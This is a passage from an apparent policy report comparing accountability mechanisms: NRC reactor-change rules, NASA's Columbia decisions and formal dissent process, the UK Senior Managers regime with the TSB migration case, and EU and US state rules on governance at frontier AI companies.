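In the 1999 revision, the NRC replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase", and "may be created" with "would create". An operator no longer had to prove that a new type of accident was impossible, and needed an amendment only if one could reasonably conclude that the change made such an accident possible. The NRC also replaced the undefined "margin of safety" with two criteria that were more specific, one on the limits for barriers and one on the methods of calculation.

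"Minimal" is also vague, but the NRC explained it in detail. For radiation doses, it gave the one-tenth formula and several worked examples. For the likelihood of equipment failure, it described typical cases instead of setting a number. Adding a drain line with suitable valves would generally be acceptable. A change would not be acceptable if it pushed the stress in a pipe above the limit in the engineering code or broke a commitment to keep backup systems separate.

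Some commenters thought the revision unnecessary and wanted the NRC simply to endorse the industry's guide. That would have been quicker, but the NRC had already found parts of the guide unacceptable under the old wording, and endorsing them would have left the text and the practice in conflict. Another commenter warned that putting definitions into the rule would force the NRC to go through formal rulemaking whenever it changed an interpretation. The agency accepted this drawback for the sake of clarity. Having definitions in the rule also makes it harder for either side to change the meaning of a term without telling the public.

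The industry revised its guide to match. A draft of the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 96-07* from February 2000 described the result as a refinement of longstanding industry practice. The NRC endorsed the guide that November in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000), and the new criteria took effect 90 days later. To some extent, the regulator had changed the law to fit the conduct of the companies it regulates, but it did so openly, after considering comments from 60 organisations and individuals, and it did not accept everything the industry wanted. For instance, it did not accept a proposal from some commenters that operators should be free to let doses rise to the legal limit.

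Inspectors now review screenings and evaluations using the same texts that engineers use to write them. The NRC's 2021 manual for this work refers inspectors to the rule, the 1999 notice and NEI 96-07, and states that it adds no new interpretation. Inspectors are therefore less likely to apply an interpretation the operator has never seen, though disagreements can still occur.

### Digital controls

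Doubt about the test can also discourage a plant from making improvements. Most American reactors were built with analogue controls, which have become harder to maintain as suppliers stop making the parts. Suppose a plant wants to replace the separate analogue controllers on its two emergency pumps with digital controllers. The new controllers can detect many of their own faults and may well be more reliable. But if both run the same software, a single programming error could stop both pumps at once.

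The 1999 notice supports two answers. It allows an operator to replace one type of component with another if the safety report already covers the ways the new one can fail. But it treats a change as more than minimal if it undermines a commitment to have independent backups. The digital controllers fit both descriptions, and engineers cannot reliably calculate the probability that software contains an undiscovered error. The sixth criterion is a further obstacle, because the safety report may not cover the loss of both pumps together.

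An operator in this position could apply for an amendment and wait, or install the controllers and risk a dispute with an inspector. Many did neither and kept the old equipment, which required no decision from anyone. The test was meant to protect safety, but here it encouraged operators to keep ageing controls instead of installing equipment that might have been safer.

The NRC endorsed industry guidance on digital upgrades in 2002, but it remained unclear how to show that a shared software failure was unlikely enough. The NRC clarified this in a 2018 supplement. Operators may rely on a documented engineering judgement based on the design, the quality of the development work and the equipment's operating history. They must conclude that a shared failure is much less likely than the single failures in the safety report, and about as likely as other shared failures that the report leaves out,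 such as those caused by maintenance errors. The supplement was not aimed at replacements of the systems that shut down the reactor in an emergency, where a software error could do the most harm.

The industry also drafted an appendix to NEI 96-07 on digital changes. Comments on one draft warned that its misinterpretations would leave operators and inspectors uncertain, and that its examples were too incomplete to guide a screening. The Nuclear Energy Institute later wrote separate guidance on digital changes for research and test reactors. Hart observed that guidelines for interpretation need interpreting themselves. That applies here, although each document reduced the number of cases in doubt.

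### The proposed changes of 2026

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. On 1 July 2026 the agency issued its largest package of reactor changes, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would amend 10 CFR 50.59 in two ways.

Operators could use a probabilistic risk assessment to answer the first two questions, on the likelihood of accidents and equipment failures. This model estimates how often different combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's expert advisers, gives the numerical limits. A change would have to raise the frequency of core damage by less than one event in two million years of operation ($5 \times 10^{-7}$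 a year). The total frequency would have to stay below one event in 10,000 years ($10^{-4}$ a year). Stricter limits would apply to large, early releases of radioactive material.

Engineers and inspectors would find it harder to dispute a number than the word "minimal", provided they trusted the model. But the permitted step would stay the same size as a plant approached the ceiling, whereas the permitted step for doses shrinks. A plant halfway to the ceiling, at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, could make nearly 100 changes of almost the maximum size before reaching it. Each change would also have to preserve safety margins and "defence in depth", the principle of having several independent layers of protection. The committee supported the proposal overall but found little guidance on how operators should judge these two conditions. NRC staff currently check such judgements when they review applications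 for amendments based on risk assessments. Under the proposal, operators could make them alone, so the committee recommended that early inspections concentrate on them.

The proposal leaves the criteria on the consequences of accidents unchanged, so the ventilation in the earlier example would still need an amendment, although Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the new option as covering consequences as well as likelihood.

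The second amendment would relax the eighth criterion. An operator could adopt some new calculation methods without approval if the NRC had already approved its programme for checking that type of model. The NRC argues that the present rule discourages operators from using more accurate tools by making them seek licence amendments. Digital controls raised much the same problem. The drawback is that the operator's own checking programme would have to prevent engineers from choosing a method because it gives a convenient answer.

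Both amendments would replace some reviews done before a change with inspections done after it, and those inspections require experienced staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts.

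NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in July that the commissioners would probably review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Until a final rule takes effect, the 1999 criteria apply. The agency has also tried to shorten the wait for operators who need its approval. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), new hearing rules published on 3 November generally place contested licence amendments on a track meant for 12-month schedules. If the NRC keeps to those schedules, operators will have less reason to avoid asking for approval.

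## NASA: requests without an owner, and the right to formal dissent

In January 2003, NASA engineers wanted pictures of the damaged space shuttle Columbia. They learned that they had to show a "mandatory need" for them, but they did not know what would count as one. Engineers at an American nuclear plant, by contrast, can look up the eight criteria that determine whether they need the regulator's approval. The NASA engineers never got the pictures. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. NASA has since given people who disagree with a decision a formal right to take it to a higher level.

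### Three requests for pictures

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January, a large piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers reviewing the launch films saw the strike the next day. They had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in the ascent, and no camera had recorded the damage, so they wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit.

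The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, or CAIB, counted three separate requests in its report of August 2003.

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the group reviewing the films | Wayne Hale, a shuttle programme manager | Hale called a military representative on 22 January |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, on behalf of worried staff | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin called a military support office that day, but only to gather information |
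| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team | Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering directorate | Shack replied the next day that the shuttle's engineering office was not requesting outside help |

None of these requests followed the official route. During a flight, a request was supposed to go through the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support, to the Mission Management Team, chaired by Linda Ham. The flight dynamics officer would then contact the military. Rocha's team went through the engineering directorate instead, largely because the managers on the official route had taken no part in the team's work.

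Mission rules required a careful examination of any event classified as "out of family", meaning outside previous experience. United Space Alliance had classified the strike this way, so the Debris Assessment Team was formed. The team reported its plans and results to the Mission Evaluation Room but received no direction in return. CAIB found that no mission manager appeared to "own" the team's actions.

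On the morning of 22 January, Hale asked the military to start planning and tried to have the flight dynamics officer make the request official. Austin told Ham what the two of them had done. According to the board's chronology, reproduced in Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*, Ham then asked several senior colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. They had none and knew of no official request. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

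Ham had not asked the Debris Assessment Team, the group analysing the strike, and later said she had not known its members wanted pictures. But she ended their request as well as Page's when she stopped the military's preparations.

Ham also objected that turning the shuttle to make the wing visible would interrupt the crew's experiments, and that earlier pictures had not been very sharp. Notes from that day record her view that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do, and CAIB found no evidence that anyone had tried to find out.

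### What "mandatory need" meant

A United Space Alliance manager told the team's other co-chair, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". The team discussed the phrase that afternoon. When CAIB later asked members what it meant, most shrugged. They thought the need was obvious but could not point to anything that made the pictures mandatory.

The demand was also circular, because the team had to show that the damage was serious before it could get the pictures it needed to assess it. The engineers were estimating the damage with Crater, a computer model calibrated on debris of about three cubic inches, although the foam was some 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this result because the model usually overestimated damage. They could not narrow the uncertainty without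 knowing where the foam had hit.

CAIB objected that NASA had reversed the burden of proof by making engineers show that the shuttle was unsafe. The American nuclear rule instead makes the operator justify going ahead without approval.

NASA had labelled foam loss loosely for years, which made the engineers' task harder. The shuttle's original specifications did not allow the tank to shed foam, yet pictures showed foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. After a 1992 flight, one NASA office closed the problem as an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that it was not a safety issue. NASA's definition of an accepted risk required the circumstances behind it to be unlikely to recur. The piece that hit Columbia came from a part of the tank that had shed foam on about one in ten of the flights with adequate pictures, so the problem hardly met that definition. Anyone who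 called the strike dangerous in January 2003 would have contradicted a conclusion that NASA's launch reviews had repeatedly approved.

### Why nobody took the next step

After hearing of the refusal on 22 January, Rocha wrote an email calling it "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" but showed it only to a colleague. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command and had deferred to management's judgement. The next day Barbara Conte, from the directorate that ran mission control, offered to seek the pictures through her own channels. Rocha declined because he thought the programme's managers would still have to agree. The team also considered adding a slide about the pictures to its presentation, but decided against it. Some members told CAIB that they had feared ridicule if they contradicted the prevailing view.

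The engineers therefore believed that management had considered and rejected their request. However, the refusal was partly a response to steps Hale and Austin had taken, and CAIB found that managers had not intended it as a final answer to the team.

The managers were waiting for the engineers to raise concerns. After the accident, they argued that anyone with a safety concern had been obliged to raise it. Ham told reporters in July 2003 that she had never received a formal request for pictures, according to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003). No request had reached her through the official route, but she knew that somebody wanted the pictures because she had spent part of a morning finding out who.

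NASA's safety staff could have stepped in. Bryan O'Connor, its most senior safety official, heard about a possible request on 22 January and deferred to the shuttle's managers. Another safety manager had been told that the strike was "in family", the opposite of the classification that had led NASA to create the team.

The engineers' conclusions also weakened their case for requesting pictures. On 24 January the team reported that its analysis, despite large uncertainties, did not show a threat to the flight. Those at Ham's meeting heard a short spoken summary and asked no technical questions, and the official minutes did not mention the strike. By 27 January Rocha and several other engineers had agreed that there was no safety problem, although many still wanted pictures. Pressing for them while endorsing an analysis that made them seem unnecessary would have taken unusual confidence. CAIB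 accepted that engineers should speak up, but thought managers had a corresponding and "perhaps greater" duty to give them a workable way to do so.

Pictures might not have saved the crew. CAIB asked NASA to study a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis, which was being prepared for its own flight. The study found that a rescue would have been challenging but feasible if nothing went wrong in the preparations and managers knew of the damage before the seventh day of the flight. The seventh day was 22 January, when NASA cancelled the request for pictures. Page's request, made on the second day, was therefore the most valuable, but Hale did not call the military about it until five days later. A deadline for answering such requests might have mattered as much as what NASA decided.

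### Authority outside the programme

CAIB blamed the organisation as well as the people involved. The shuttle programme was responsible for schedule and costs, but also for safety, technical requirements and exceptions to them. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority would grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently check that a shuttle was ready to launch.

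Under that arrangement, people who did not have to worry about the next launch date would have classified the foam strikes. NASA later established three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that they are separate from the managers who run programmes, and that a dispute between the two sides rises to the next level in each. Both lines of authority lead to the NASA Administrator, who heads the agency and answers to the government for its budget and schedule, so technical authority is independent of a programme but not of the Administrator. NASA (2018) was still considering how technical authority should be funded, alongside ways to improve the dissent process.

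The remedy for pictures was simpler. In testimony published by SpaceRef, NASA's leadership explained that the military would have helped if the agency had called the matter urgent, but that NASA had had "no basis upon which to determine urgency". NASA therefore asked the government's imagery agency to provide pictures of every later mission, which CAIB had recommended making a standard requirement. When pictures are routine, engineers don't have to prove they need them and managers don't have to find out who asked.

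### The steps of a formal dissent

Most disagreements cannot be removed in this way. NASA created a procedure for these, called the dissenting opinion process, and renamed it "formal dissent" in August 2020 (NASA 2023, change log). According to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018), the dissenter must believe that a decision needs to change "for the good of NASA" and must ask higher management to review it.

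The procedure has five steps:

1. After an open discussion, each member of the team can agree with the decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent.
2. The dissenter and the decision-maker write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends.
3. They present it together to the next higher level. Managers at least two levels above the original decision must also hear of the dispute.
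4. The higher level decides, and its decision goes into the project's records.
5. A dissenter who is dissatisfied with the process or the outcome can appeal to the next level, and eventually to the Administrator.

The joint account is probably the most useful part. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* explains that even if writing the account does not resolve the dispute, it presents the issue more clearly to the next level. Writing it also forces the two sides to talk. If Ham and Rocha had been required to write one page together on 22 January, she would have learned that the damage team wanted the pictures, and he would have learned that her refusal was not a considered answer to the team.

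The procedure also makes it legitimate to go over a manager's head, which Rocha had been unwilling to do. In return, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* requires the dissenter to be competent in the matter and to raise the concern promptly, with reasons. These conditions are sensible, but a manager could use the competence requirement to dismiss an engineer from a neighbouring field. Engineers at NASA's Langley centre who had privately worried about Columbia's landing gear explained afterwards that people "need to stick to their expertise".

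NASA's rules also contain a weak interim default. A dispute between a project manager and a technical authority should preferably be resolved before the disputed work begins, but a dissent does not automatically stop the work, because the manager may proceed at risk in the meantime after informing the next level.

### Two "no-go" votes in 2006

In June 2006 NASA met to decide whether the shuttle Discovery could fly in July. The dispute was again about foam on the fuel tank, this time on about 34 "ice/frost ramps", which insulated the brackets holding a cable tray and a pressure line. NASA had not yet issued the 2007 version of its project rules, which the FAQs explain, but the disagreement went to the Administrator much as it would have under those rules.

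O'Connor, who had deferred to the shuttle's managers in 2003, was still head of safety. This time he and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted "no-go". Both refused to concur when they signed the Certificate of Flight Readiness, the official approval for a launch. They wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that propulsion engineers from three NASA centres had also objected, calling the risk "unacceptable" and warning that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program".

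Administrator Michael Griffin decided to fly. In *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*, he argued that falling foam would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit safely, and that if foam damaged the heat shield, the crew could try to repair it or shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle fetched them. Harwood (2006) reports in *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* that Griffin also rejected the engineers' rating of the danger as "probable/catastrophic".

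NASA also had no better ramp available. Spaceflight Now reported that when NASA tested a redesigned ramp in a wind tunnel, a large chunk blew off, while the old design shed only a little foam in similar conditions. This supported flying with the old ramp but did not prove it safe. Engineers believed that the old ramps would not shed pieces heavier than 0.2 pounds (about 90 grams), but they could not explain why or rule out heavier ones.

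Part of the disagreement may have come from the rating. Harwood (2006), in *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks*, explains that "probable" referred to the 17 flights the shuttle programme had left, and that some engineers disputed the rating. If it meant an even chance of a catastrophe at some point in those flights, the risk on each flight would be about 4 per cent, since $1 - 0.96^{17} \approx 0.5$. Griffin could accept that risk for a single flight while engineers rightly insisted that NASA should not accept it for all 17. Even so, a 4 per cent chance of losing a shuttle is high, and whether to accept it was a judgement about values that wind tunnel tests could not settle.

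O'Connor and Scolese did not try to stop the launch after Griffin's decision, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait on the station for rescue. They gave this reason in handwritten notes on the certificate, which Harwood (2006) describes in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*. They objected to the risk of losing the vehicle. In a joint statement published by NASA (2006), they wrote that the ramps needed a redesign but did not threaten the crew's safe return.

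This narrowed the dispute to how likely the damage was and whether to risk the shuttle, since both sides agreed that the crew had a refuge. But the refuge depended on the crew or mission control finding any damage before re-entry, and on NASA launching a second shuttle, probably with similar foam on its tank. If either assumption had been wrong, a risk to the shuttle would also have been a risk to the crew.

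Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely. Its return is weak evidence about who was right, because with the odds in the example, a safe flight was very likely whichever side was right.

Spaceflight Now noted that this was the first shuttle flight with a system formally classified as an "unacceptable risk". In practice the label was a recommendation rather than a prohibition, and the Administrator could reject it. But it ensured that Griffin could not approve the flight without knowing the objection.

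### Starliner and the limits of procedure

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024. The flight was meant to last eight to 14 days, but the propulsion system developed faults in orbit. After tests on the ground, NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty that September. The two astronauts came home in March 2025 on a SpaceX craft.

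An independent team began investigating the flight in February 2025, and NASA released its report on 19 February 2026. NASA classified the flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) notes that NASA had put the losses of Challenger and Columbia in the same category. The investigators found hardware failures and gaps in qualification, the testing meant to show that equipment can do its job in flight. They also blamed NASA's leadership and culture. Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026) reports that they described breakdowns in communication and unprofessional conduct during the mission.

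NASA shared the blame with its contractor, Boeing. In the announcement reproduced in Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*, the agency acknowledged that Boeing had built Starliner but NASA had "accepted it and launched two astronauts to space". The agency owns the decision to put astronauts in a spacecraft, even when a company owns the design. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* reported that NASA planned leadership changes, while Boeing pointed to changes it had already made in its culture.

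By 2024, NASA had had a written dissent procedure for well over a decade, but the investigators' findings suggest that it did not ensure people argued constructively or leaders listened well. The procedure is also best suited to a single, identifiable decision, such as whether to launch on 1 July. Starliner had had problems on its earlier uncrewed flights, and an agency can gradually get used to faults, as NASA had with falling foam, without making any one decision that an engineer would think to challenge. Despite the failings in leadership, NASA chose the safer way home for the crew and brought the capsule back empty.

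### What a dissenter gains without a veto

A formal dissent gives an engineer the right to a hearing and a decision, but not to stop a launch. That is more than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has, since the "filibuster" clause lets the company's leadership decide without hearing from the group. There is a reasonable case against giving every dissenter a veto. Spaceflight always involves some danger, specialists often disagree, and letting any one of them ground a shuttle would probably have ended the programme. It would also have made colleagues much more reluctant to invite objections.

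The right to formal dissent is less useful to people who don't know whether anyone has made a decision they could dissent from. Rocha's team first needed a manager with a duty to answer its request. The right also takes more courage to use at the bottom of an organisation than at the top. O'Connor and Scolese headed their own lines of authority and could object directly to the Administrator. A young analyst who fears ridicule may never use the same right unless managers ask for objections before they announce their own view.

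The main gain for those who do use formal dissent is that a specific person becomes responsible for the decision. CAIB had criticised NASA's launch reviews because they ended in a consensus signed by everyone involved, which in effect made no one accountable. In 2006, two senior officials withheld their agreement, and Griffin had to explain in public why he was overruling them. If Discovery had been lost, he could not have claimed, as Ham did in 2003, that nobody had formally raised the matter with him.

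## Laws that require someone to be responsible: British banking and frontier AI

Michael Griffin had to answer for the shuttle launch of 2006 because two officials had refused in writing to approve it. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires banks to decide in advance who will answer for each part of their business. The European Union and several American states now have rules on how frontier AI companies organise responsibility, but a company can comply with most of them without telling the public who is in charge.

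### Naming the person in charge

The regime is a response to the financial crisis of 2008. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making", according to the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The commission warned that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how banks treat customers and behave in markets. The regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms.

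People in the most senior posts need a regulator's approval before they start. Each has a statement of responsibilities that lists what they answer for, and the bank keeps a responsibilities map that shows how the posts fit together. Regulators publish a list of prescribed responsibilities, such as outsourcing and the handling of whistleblowers, and the bank has to assign each one to a senior manager. An employee with a question about outsourcing can therefore find out which manager is responsible for it.

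Companies and committees cannot hold these posts. In its current guidance, *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026), the Prudential Regulation Authority says it expects to approve individuals, and that each should be the most senior person responsible for the area. If two people share a post, each answers for all of it. A bank may split responsibility for technology and operations between up to three people of equal rank, but their statements must make clear who has which part.

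Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules. The phrase is deliberately vague, because steps that are reasonable at a small building society would be inadequate at an international bank. When the PRA judges a manager, it considers the firm's size and complexity, how well the manager delegated, and how long they had been in the post. As in Hart's example of negligence, managers may learn only years later that they misjudged the standard.

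### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, still ran on the computers of its former owner, Lloyds, when the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015. Sabadell wanted to move TSB to a version of its own system, which its IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and operate. Carlos Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS in Spain before he became TSB's chief information officer in October 2015. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) on his case says that his statement of responsibilities covered the design and management of the migration. He was also responsible for TSB's outsourcing to SABIS, so he had to judge the work of a company he had recently led.

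TSB missed its first migration date, in November 2017, and Abarca was instrumental in the decision to postpone. The new plan included 15 principles for limiting risk. In January 2018 TSB's risk staff warned that an April migration would depart from three of them. The services that had moved early, including the mobile app and cash machines, had run into problems, but TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could manage the rest.

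SABIS in turn relied on 85 other suppliers, four of which it considered critical. On 5 April it wrote to Abarca that some tests were unfinished but it felt "comfortable" they would reveal no cause for concern. Three of the critical suppliers had confirmed they were ready. The fourth did so on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds system. Nearly all these assurances mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

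Abarca did not ask for an update. On 17 April he attested to the board that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." His attestation was part of a 972-page memorandum recommending the move. It was identical to the other executives' attestations except for one extra paragraph about SABIS. The letter from SABIS was in an electronic data room but not in the board's papers.

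TSB switched to a new system over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data transferred intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches, and TSB could not go back to the old system. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December.

TSB and Abarca had always intended to migrate only when the bank was ready. But "ready" can mean that the suppliers have finished their tests or that they expect to finish them in time. The PRA objected that the assurances were partly "forward looking statements of good intention", when the board needed statements of fact. Abarca had passed on the assurances without checking whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims, and his own attestation repeated what SABIS expected to do.

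The PRA fined him £81,620 in April 2023, five years after the migration. It calculated the fine by taking 15 per cent of his income in the last tax year before the migration ($0.15 \times £777{,}357 \approx £116{,}600$) and deducting 30 per cent because he agreed to settle. It did not find that he had acted dishonestly or recklessly. The PRA had already fined TSB £18.9 million, after the same 30 per cent discount.

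Abarca's written responsibilities made it hard for him to argue that supervising SABIS was somebody else's job, but they did not make him supervise it well. The suppliers vouched for themselves to SABIS, SABIS vouched for them to Abarca, and Abarca vouched for SABIS to the board, so the board had his assurance but little evidence for it. The signatures on Meta's chatbot rulebook offered similarly weak protection. A named owner is more useful if the people relying on the owner's word can also see the evidence for it. Here, the board would have needed to see only the two-week-old letter and its list of unfinished tests.

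### What the regulator's evaluation found

The PRA evaluated the regime in 2019 and 2020. It reviewed regulatory data, interviewed practitioners and advisers, and surveyed its own supervisors and a sample of 140 firms, of which about 120 answered. Among senior managers, 94 per cent thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96 per cent of the staff who administer it in their firms. About 70 per cent of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

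Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than a tenth of the 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. That is a minor weakness, since 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 fairly accurately. A more serious weakness is that the PRA was asking firms it supervises whether its own policy worked, and it advised some caution for this reason. It also cited an independent Banking Standards Board survey of bank employees, in which the share who believed that their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. This is better evidence because the employees had less reason to please the PRA, but the improvement is smaller and may have had other causes.

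Disciplinary records are harder to interpret. A firm must notify the regulator if it disciplines someone for breaking the conduct rules. Senior managers held some 7,850 posts between them, and the PRA received 16 such notices about them in about four and a half years. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events for which they cut someone's bonus, but the figures did not show that the regime had increased the cuts. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020) reported that the FCA had opened 34 investigations under the regime and imposed one fine. These numbers could be low because managers had become more careful or because firms and regulators rarely pursued them.

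The regime may have had more effect on ordinary supervision. When PRA supervisors identify a risk at a bank, they increasingly write to ask which senior manager is responsible for dealing with it. In 2018 Sam Woods, who headed the PRA, described this as asking "which senior manager is on the hook" and what will happen if that person fails. The bank then has to find an owner for a problem that may not have existed when it wrote its statements of responsibilities.

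### Paperwork and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

Critics of personal liability argue that it makes people collect documents to protect themselves. A manager who may have to show years later that they took "reasonable steps" has good reason to obtain a signed assurance from everyone involved, even if the assurances don't make the work safer. TSB's outside consultants alone had produced more than 40 reports on the migration, and Abarca had requested the SABIS letter as "comfort" about the new platform. Liability can also make a manager too cautious if regulators punish bad approvals but nobody punishes needless delays.

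The Abarca decision partly answers the first objection, because the PRA fined a manager who had obtained the paperwork but not tested it. Nervous executives may respond by asking harder questions, but they may also respond by commissioning another report. On excessive caution, the PRA's evaluation found that early anxiety about the regime had faded, though some firms still had trouble recruiting technology specialists from outside finance.

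There is plenty of evidence that the regime creates routine paperwork. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses to a government consultation held in 2025. Firms complained that they had to update statements of responsibilities for small changes such as temporary cover. They complained most about certification, which requires them to confirm every year that thousands of employees below the senior managers are fit for their jobs. Several respondents called the certificate a formality. Firms have an obvious interest in lower costs, and some respondents saw value in the rules. A minority defended certification as a support for accountability below senior management, and others warned that responsibilities could become diluted without clear statements.

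The government and the regulators aim to halve the burden. The first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS12/26* (2026) lets firms submit updated statements and maps every six months instead of after each change. If a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, the firm now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement. Previously, the regulator also had to decide within those 12 weeks. Anyone filling in during the vacancy now has to meet the same conduct standards as an approved manager.

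On 22 October the regulators proposed to abolish certification and to let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators instead of seeking their approval. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that the FCA puts the regime's cost at £434.5 million a year and expects it to fall by about 53 per cent. The proposals would also remove nine of the prescribed responsibilities. Firms would still have to keep their statements and maps up to date but would no longer send revised versions to the regulators. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027. According to the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), the main changes depend on a bill that the government introduced in May.

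Abarca's category of post, "other overall responsibility", would disappear at many firms. The National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) explains that the regulators think firms have overused it as a catch-all. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) adds that firms would have to reassign its duties to other senior managers. A chief information officer with Abarca's duties would probably come under the chief operations function, which covers technology. That post would still need approval in advance. DLA Piper's *Senior Managers And Certification Regime Reform* (2026) reports that both regulators justified keeping this requirement by pointing to the operational risks of frontier AI systems and cyber incidents.

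The proposals keep the personal duty and remove many of the forms around it, so the regulators evidently think most of the benefit comes from the duty. That seems plausible, but they would lose a routine way of noticing when a responsibility has no owner. If a bank lets its internal map go out of date, the PRA may find out only after something has failed.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers to public safety, health or society. A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

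In the eighth commitment of that chapter, companies agree to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The code divides the work into four responsibilities and describes a sufficient arrangement for each.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or an independent council |
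| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk assessments and checking the process | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board or council whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

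Banks use a similar division. TSB's business managers, risk department and internal auditors each gave the board a view on the migration. The code's most useful addition is the separation in the third row. The only person judging whether a product is safe should not be an executive waiting to release it, or someone who reports on the risk while running the research. Companies must also give these people adequate resources and promote a culture in which staff can challenge decisions about risk.

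The AI Act's duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, order changes and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the PRA, the Commission does not approve the individuals who hold the four responsibilities or fine them for failing to take reasonable steps.

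### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, the California law in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework for its frontier models and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out its procedures. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

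The law does not prescribe the form of internal governance, so a company could probably satisfy the requirement by describing either a chain of named officers with deadlines or a single committee with no fixed schedule. Because companies must follow their frameworks, vague commitments are safer for them than precise ones. A company that promises a ruling within two days breaks the law if the ruling takes three, a risk it could largely avoid by promising only "appropriate review".

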